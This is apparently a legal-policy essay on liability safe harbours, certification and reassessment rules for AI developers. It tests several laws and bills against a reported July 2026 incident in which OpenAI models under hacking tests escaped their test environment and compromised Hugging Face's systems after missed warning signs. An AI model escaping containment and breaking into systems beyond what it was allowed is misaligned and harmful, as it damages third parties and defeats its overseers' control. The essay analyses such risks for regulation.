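The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, but had to act if it had evidence that they might not comply. The court left the certifier's liability to patients largely to national law. A statute for AI should therefore specify what a certifier must check and to whom it owes that duty.

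The objection to certifier liability is that it could prevent a certification profession from forming. An audit firm with $5 million cannot pay for a $500 million accident, and insurers are already wary of AI. A sensible compromise would require certifiers to carry a fixed amount of insurance and cap their liability for honest mistakes at that amount, with no cap if they knew a certificate was false. But the cap becomes harder to justify as the developer's protection grows, because if certification were a complete defence, the certifier could be the only party left to sue.

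### Which changes should require a new assessment

A certificate describes a product on the day someone tested it. The maker of a thermostat may sell the same model for years, but an AI developer may change its chatbot every few weeks. Illinois requires a new transparency report before a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A safe harbour needs a more exact trigger, since both sides would argue about "substantially" after every accident. Four kinds of change matter most:

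- New weights. Because retraining can change answers on unrelated subjects, the certifier should repeat the full test.
- New tools. A chatbot that could only recommend a drug may now be able to order it. The certifier should test the new actions, and also the old advice if the tool feeds new text into the conversation.
- New system instructions. A hidden instruction to keep answers short could remove the sentence that tells a patient to go to hospital.
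- A wider user group. The model may be identical, but 14-year-olds ask different questions from adults, so the original test conversations no longer resemble real use.

A certificate should also expire on a fixed date, even if the developer changes nothing. For example, doctors may discover that two common drugs are dangerous together, and advice that passed last year's test would then be wrong.

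If a doctor spent one minute on each of the 300,000 replies in the full test, the work would take 5,000 hours. A developer that adjusts its instructions every week could not afford to repeat the test each time, so the law could allow a quick test of 30,000 conversations when only the instructions change. A single dangerous reply would trigger the full test. Suppose the chatbot originally gave dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations. If the new instructions raised that rate tenfold, the quick test would have about a 95 per cent chance of triggering the full test. If they only doubled the rate, the quick test would miss the change more often than not. If the rate stayed the same, the quick test would still trigger the full test about a quarter of the time.

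Strict rules on reassessment can backfire when a developer discovers a danger. If correcting the chatbot's advice on blood thinners meant losing protection for two months, the developer might be tempted to leave the certified but dangerous version running. A statute could let protection continue for, say, 30 days after an urgent safety fix if the developer told the certifier at once and changed nothing else.

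### What withdrawal should do to earlier harms

A certifier may withdraw a certificate after the chatbot has harmed people. Whether those people can then sue without the presumption against them should depend on why the certifier withdrew the certificate.

If the certificate expired, or new research revealed a danger that nobody could have known about, the developer should keep its protection for earlier replies because it relied on a valid certificate. If the certifier made an honest mistake, the developer should keep its protection until it knew or should have known about the mistake, and victims should be able to claim against the certifier. But if the developer obtained the certificate by hiding a failed test, it should lose its protection from the start.

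The law must also specify the date on which a developer needs a valid certificate to be protected. SB 813's original defence required one at the time of the injury. That suits a ladder, which injures people when it collapses, but a chatbot user may follow bad advice for weeks before falling ill. The date of the chatbot's reply is a better test because it identifies the version of the chatbot that caused the harm.

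#### One model, two updates

Suppose a future law presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care. On 1 February 2028, the developer of the medical chatbot gets a one-year certificate for version 1. The certificate covers general health questions from adults, but not the use of tools.

On 10 May the developer releases version 2, with new weights that give it a friendlier tone. The certifier repeats the full test and approves the new version on 20 June. On 15 September the developer releases version 3. The weights are the same, but the chatbot can now reorder prescriptions, and the developer has opened it to anyone aged 13 or over. The developer does not tell the certifier. A second certifier notices the change during a random recheck, and the certificate is withdrawn on 1 December.

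| Date of the harmful reply | Version | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 1 | Yes |
| 25 May | 2 | No, because the certifier had not yet approved the new weights |
| 10 July | 2 | Yes |
| 20 October, to a 15-year-old | 3 | No, because the certificate covered only adults |
| 10 December | 3 | No, because the certificate has ended |

The people harmed in May, October and December still have to prove that the developer was careless.

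The case is harder for an adult who asked an ordinary health question on 20 October. The certificate covered that use, and the weights had not changed, but the new tool might still have affected the reply. The developer broke the rule by not reporting the update, so it should lose the presumption unless it can prove that the update did not affect the reply.

Suppose the patient who received the reply of 10 July followed it for months and collapsed on 5 October. If the date of the reply counts, the developer keeps the presumption, because version 2 had a valid certificate that day. A rule based on the date of injury could remove the presumption because of an update unrelated to the harm. The same rule could also give a developer undeserved protection for advice it gave before the certifier had approved the new version, for example if someone acted on the reply of 25 May and fell ill on 25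 June.

Finally, if the December investigation reveals that the developer hid failed tests on blood thinners from both assessments, the developer should also lose the presumption for the replies of 3 March and 10 July. By then, the person harmed in March may have given up a claim because a lawyer said the certificate made it hopeless. The statute should therefore restart the time limit for such claims on the day the public learns of the deception.

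## Testing present AI laws and bills against one incident

The certificate law in that example is invented. Real laws and bills protect AI developers in other ways, and the easiest way to compare them is to apply each one to the same event, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The attack, and a worse version of it

Hugging Face runs a website where companies and researchers store and share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A model that OpenAI kept for internal research was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed and failed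 to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of tests.

OpenAI had already published the kind of documents that some of these bills call for. Its Preparedness Framework described how it handled dangerous capabilities, and it had issued safety reports with models such as GPT-5.3-Codex. It had also signed the EU's code of practice. But OpenAI publishes the safety reports when it releases a model, and it had not released this one.

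Hugging Face was the main victim, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, a November 2026 note from the law firm Baker Botts, says that none of the incidents the leading AI laboratories had recently disclosed caused that much damage or widespread deaths.

Suppose the agents had also destroyed models and data that thousands of companies kept on Hugging Face. Nobody is hurt, but the damage comes to $2 billion. One victim is a small Chicago firm that makes software for hearing tests. It kept the only copy of its main model on the site and has to spend $3 million rebuilding it.

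### What the victims could claim anyway

California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer system or data sue anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses it or causes someone else to. Hugging Face and the hearing-test firm could both try to sue OpenAI under this law. OpenAI would reply that it did not know what its agents were doing at the time.

A version of that argument is already before a court, although neither company brought the case. On 29 September 2026 a legal non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on AB 316, the Californian law that stops a defendant from arguing that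 its AI caused the harm autonomously. That helps LASST establish who did the hacking, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. AB 316 also refers to AI that harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI may point out that its agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

Negligence is the other obvious claim, and the warning signs would be strong evidence that OpenAI was careless. However, California courts generally refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as sales lost while a website is down. The hearing-test firm would therefore have to persuade the court that deleting its model damaged its property.

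A safe harbour matters only if it changes those claims or the penalties a government could add. The table covers three laws and five proposals. The proposals are an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, a federal bill on AI tools for professionals (the RISE Act), a House bill on the largest developers (the FRONTIER Act), a draft by Anthropic (the AEGIS Act), and the White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress.

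| Measure | Does it apply to the real attack? | Does it apply to the $2bn version? | What the developer must show | What victims can still claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law | No | No | Nothing | All ordinary claims |
| Colorado AI law, from January 2027 | No | No | Nothing | All ordinary claims |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful, because OpenAI had not released the main model | Doubtful, for the same reason | If it applies, that it met its regulatory duties, for example by following the code | All claims under national law |
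| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled) | Probably not, because the damage was too small | Probably | Published safety documents or a substitute, and no intent or recklessness | Real attack: all ordinary claims. $2bn version: nothing from OpenAI if it qualifies |
| RISE Act (bill) | No | No | Nothing | All ordinary claims |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, as a loss of control | Yes | That it followed its framework, had outside checks and reported the incident | Ordinary claims |
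| AEGIS Act (private draft) | Probably, as an incident to report | Probably | That it tested its models, published plans and reported the incident | Ordinary claims, on published accounts |
| White House framework (recommendations) | Not by itself | Not by itself | Nothing | Ordinary claims, though Congress might override some state laws specific to AI |

### Laws that deal only with regulators

#### Texas

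The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans a short list of uses, and most of the bans depend on intent. For example, nobody may develop an AI system intended to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face themselves rather than encouraging a person to do it, and no one suggests that OpenAI built them for any purpose on the list. The attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that a company has not deployed, so the Act would do little about accidents during testing even if its bans were wider.

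The Act's link to NIST is weaker than summaries of the law tend to suggest. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing, by following state guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review route requires the company to comply substantially with NIST's generative-AI profile or another recognised framework.

It is also hard to see when a company would use this defence. If the violation is building a chatbot in order to encourage crime, the company should already know its intent without running a test. The Act presumes that companies took reasonable care and requires nothing of them in return, but this presumption makes little difference when most of the bans depend on intent.

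A company that breaks the law has 60 days to fix the violation after the attorney general gives notice. If it doesn't, it owes between $10,000 and $12,000 for each violation a court considers curable and between $80,000 and $200,000 for each violation the court considers incurable, with further daily penalties if the violation continues.

Only the state can enforce these duties. The Act provides no basis for a private suit over a violation of "this chapter or any other law". A defendant might argue that "or any other law" blocks claims under other laws. The more natural reading is that the Act creates no new right to sue and leaves existing rights unchanged, so Hugging Face would keep its claims. Anyone copying this clause should state expressly that existing rights to sue are unaffected.

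#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI act came closer to a real safe harbour. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The act presumed that developers had done so if they met its detailed requirements. It also gave companies a defence if they found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

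Nobody ever used either protection. The legislature first postponed the act from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, replaces the 2024 framework entirely. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the duty that the presumption of care had protected developers against.

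The new law takes effect in January 2027 and covers only technology used to make "consequential decisions" about people, so neither version of the attack would come under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, which the privacy group EPIC complains about. Individuals therefore cannot sue under the law, but it does not make developers immune from ordinary negligence claims.

#### The EU AI Act

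The AI Act uses the same presumption of conformity as the EU's rules for cameras. No listed standard exists yet for general-purpose models, so developers can use the code of practice to demonstrate compliance until one does. This is weaker than the presumption, and by the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

OpenAI would first argue that the Act did not apply. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The Commission could respond that developers of the most powerful models must also manage risks that arise during development, and that the code covers a model's whole life. But that argument is more convincing for a model on its way to release than for one the company meant to keep in the laboratory.

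The timing would also help OpenAI, because the attack took place in July 2026 and the Commission's power to fine suppliers of general-purpose models began in August. If agents attacked someone today and the Act applied, the fine could reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would take account of any commitments the developer had made under the code when setting the fine.

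None of that money would go to the victims. The Act gives them no claim for damages, and following the code does not protect a developer from claims under national law. The Product Liability Directive would not help either company, because only individuals can claim under it. The companies would have to show fault under the law of a member state, or sue in the United States.

### Illinois SB 3444: protection that starts at $1 billion

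Only one of the eight measures, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would change what the hearing-test firm can recover. The bill would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published certain safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in "damages to rights in property". The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, such as hacking.

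The real attack probably falls below the threshold, so OpenAI would get no protection and its victims would keep their claims. The $2 billion version is above it. The bill therefore treats a developer better when its model does more damage:

- If the agents cause $900 million of damage, OpenAI may owe $900 million.
- If they cause $1.1 billion, OpenAI may owe nothing.

Suppose only $800 million of the $2 billion was the cost of replacing lost models and data, and the rest was lost sales. It is unclear whether lost sales count as damage to "rights in property". In court, OpenAI would have to argue that the damage was enormous, while its victims argued that it was modest. The Chicago firm could not tell from its own $3 million loss whether it had a claim, because that would depend on what happened to thousands of others.

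#### The conditions

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a "safety and security protocol" and, when it releases the model, a transparency report summarising the results of its risk assessments. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, including tests, danger thresholds and safeguards. It must also illustrate what the developer "may" do if a model reaches each threshold. No one has to approve the protocol, and the developer can redact trade secrets.

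The developer must also have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. On that wording, the developer could stop following it the day after release and remain protected. The bill requires a monitoring plan only to the extent that the developer deploys the model, so a protocol could qualify without covering the kind of internal test that went wrong in July.

These conditions fit an unreleased model badly. OpenAI could not have published a report at the time of a release that never took place, and a strict court might deny it protection for that reason. But the bill offers several ways round the problem:

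- The publication conditions do not apply if the developer foresees no material difference in abilities or risks between this model and one it has already evaluated. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. That alone would not be enough, because two models of the same size can have very different abilities, and this one was running with reduced safeguards.
- A developer with a similar protocol counts as compliant if it agrees to be bound by the EU's code of practice. OpenAI has signed the code. The bill does not say that the developer must actually follow it.
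- The same applies to a developer that lets a federal agency examine and evaluate its models and release information about the results.

OpenAI would therefore have a good chance of satisfying the publication conditions. The hearing-test firm's best hope would be to show that OpenAI was reckless, and the warning signs that OpenAI missed would be central to that case. If a manager had understood that models were escaping from tests and had let the tests continue, a jury might well call that reckless. If nobody had read the alerts, OpenAI could argue that it was merely careless, in which case it would owe nothing under SB 3444. The bill also doesn't specify whether the firm must prove recklessness or OpenAI must disprove it.

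#### What happened to the bill

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026. The trade publication PPC Land described OpenAI's support for the bill as a change of approach, because the company had until then mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. The bill went to a panel on AI and social media. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote. In July, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, its compulsory audit law.

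### The RISE Act: when a professional uses the tool

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would give AI developers immunity from civil claims over errors their tools make when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would need to have published a model card, which describes how the model was trained and tested, and the specification that sets out how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about the tool's known weaknesses and keep the documents up to date. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

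The bill would not apply to either version, because no professional was using OpenAI's agents to serve a client when the agents attacked Hugging Face. It would affect the man with the head injury if he had gone to a clinic and a doctor had relied on the chatbot's advice that he could safely go home. If the chatbot's developer had met the bill's conditions, the man could sue only the doctor or the clinic.

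This is easier to defend than SB 3444, because a professional who owes the patient a duty of care stands between the tool and the patient. US law already treats many prescription drugs similarly, by requiring the manufacturer to warn the doctor instead of each patient. A doctor who knows that a chatbot often overlooks blood thinners can check for them.

However, general documentation rarely shows which reply is wrong. A doctor who follows a plausible recommendation may have acted reasonably, in which case the patient's claim against the doctor fails. The immunity would then block a claim against the only remaining defendant, the developer, even if it had been careless. A drafter could reduce this problem by letting the patient sue the developer whenever a competent professional could not reasonably have caught the error.

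### Federal bills that override state law

Even without a safe harbour, a federal law could affect victims by displacing the state law under which they sue. Two current proposals would override state rules on frontier AI, but neither seems to displace ordinary injury claims.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. The rules cover decisions to use a model internally as well as decisions to release it.

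The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Unlike SB 3444, it explicitly includes intangible property and excludes falls in share prices. The $2 billion version would therefore count as a catastrophe if the loss was mainly destroyed models and data.

The bill would also cover the real attack, despite its smaller scale, because it requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model. This is a better design than a single threshold because an escape that causes little damage can still reveal a serious danger, and regulators need to hear about it before another escape happens.

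The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It mentions no immunity, cap or presumption that a developer could use against an injured person's claim. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill would preserve "generally applicable laws".

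California's computer crime law applies to everyone, so Hugging Face's main claim should survive. AB 316 applies only to AI, but it would probably survive too, since it concerns what a defendant may argue in court and not any of the three fields. Negligence claims should also be safe, but a developer might argue that a verdict criticising its audits or its framework imposes the kind of obligation that the bill reserves for federal law. That argument is plausible because the US Supreme Court held in a 2008 medical device case that state "requirements" can include common-law duties. Congress could prevent the dispute by mentioning common law expressly. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, another Senate draft does this by protecting any generally applicable law "such as a body of common law".

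The bill might even help victims. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of its audit report, so the hearing-test firm could read what the auditor had found. If OpenAI had broken the Act, a court might also treat the breach as evidence of negligence.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could join a package eligible for a floor vote in December.

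#### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators. Evaluators that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce.

Anthropic's draft bill differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who can stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend one directly, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and no other agency could intervene, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government intervened directly in June, forcing Anthropic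 to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks.

The draft would allow a suspension only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The real attack probably would not have met that test, although a regulator could have argued that agents able to break into one company could soon do much worse elsewhere. Judged after the fact, the $2 billion version obviously would have met it.

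Neither CNA nor Baker Botts mentions any protection from damages in the draft. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but Hugging Face would sue under other laws. It was still private in early November. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks.

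#### The White House framework

The legislative framework of March 2026 recommends that Congress override state AI laws that place undue burdens on the industry. It says that states should not regulate how companies develop AI, or penalise developers when others use their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children. The recommendations change nobody's rights until Congress acts.

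The recommendation about other people's crimes would not help OpenAI here, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during its tests. The recommendation might matter a great deal if a criminal had used a released model to do the same damage. A court would then have to decide whether "penalise" covers only fines or also damages that a developer owes for carelessly omitting a safeguard. A bill based on the framework should settle this in its text. AB 316 and any state law making developers strictly liable for catastrophes would also be at greater risk under the framework than under the FRONTIER Act, because such laws single out AI.

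### Whether publication should earn protection

Supporters of these measures want uniform rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act gives developers "a single, clear national standard". SB 3444, a state bill, had the same aim. It would have accepted the EU's code or another state's similar rules in place of its own, and lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

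The case for uniform regulation is good, because a model that a company trains once may be in use in every state the next day. But uniform regulation does not require immunity from lawsuits by injured people, as the FRONTIER Act shows. Injury law also varies between states, so a developer that wants complete certainty would need Congress to standardise liability too, which is asking for much more than to avoid three sets of paperwork.

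Critics also worry about how much state law Congress would remove. In *Congress Should Do Something*, published in July, Bullock (2026) called the larger bill from which the FRONTIER Act came the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws. The sponsors split up the bill, which partly answers this objection because the FRONTIER Act itself displaces state law only in the three fields it regulates. Bullock has since called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

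The other argument is that protection encourages developers to disclose more. If they publish how they test their models and what they found, researchers can criticise the methods, customers can compare products, and victims' lawyers know which documents to ask for. Without some reward, a company may prefer to publish little, because any promise it makes can be used against it, as California's suit against OpenAI illustrates.

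SB 3444 was a poor exchange from the beginning. California had required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports since January 2026, a month before Cunningham filed his bill. Illinois would have given up the claims of people harmed in a catastrophe in return for documents much like those OpenAI already had to publish. The RISE Act would require more in return, because most laws do not require a full specification of a model's behaviour.

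Critics of both bills object that publishing a safety plan does not make a model safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this objection, because OpenAI had published its framework and its models still broke out. Supporters can fairly reply that no rule prevents every accident, and that SB 3444 withholds protection from reckless developers. That reply would justify reducing a fine for a company that had been open about its risks, but not making the hearing-test firm bear a $3 million loss that OpenAI carelessly caused.

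A related objection is that nobody checks the documents' quality. SB 3444 would give a developer the same immunity whether its protocol was vague or excellent. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by having a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks and requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their precautions were adequate. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified were inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

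Even that check has a weakness as a basis for legal protection, because under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass that test despite a substantial chance of causing a disaster, and the people harmed might not be the ones who benefited. An IVO could honestly approve OpenAI's research model because it might speed up medical research, but the Chicago firm would still need $3 million to replace what the model destroyed.
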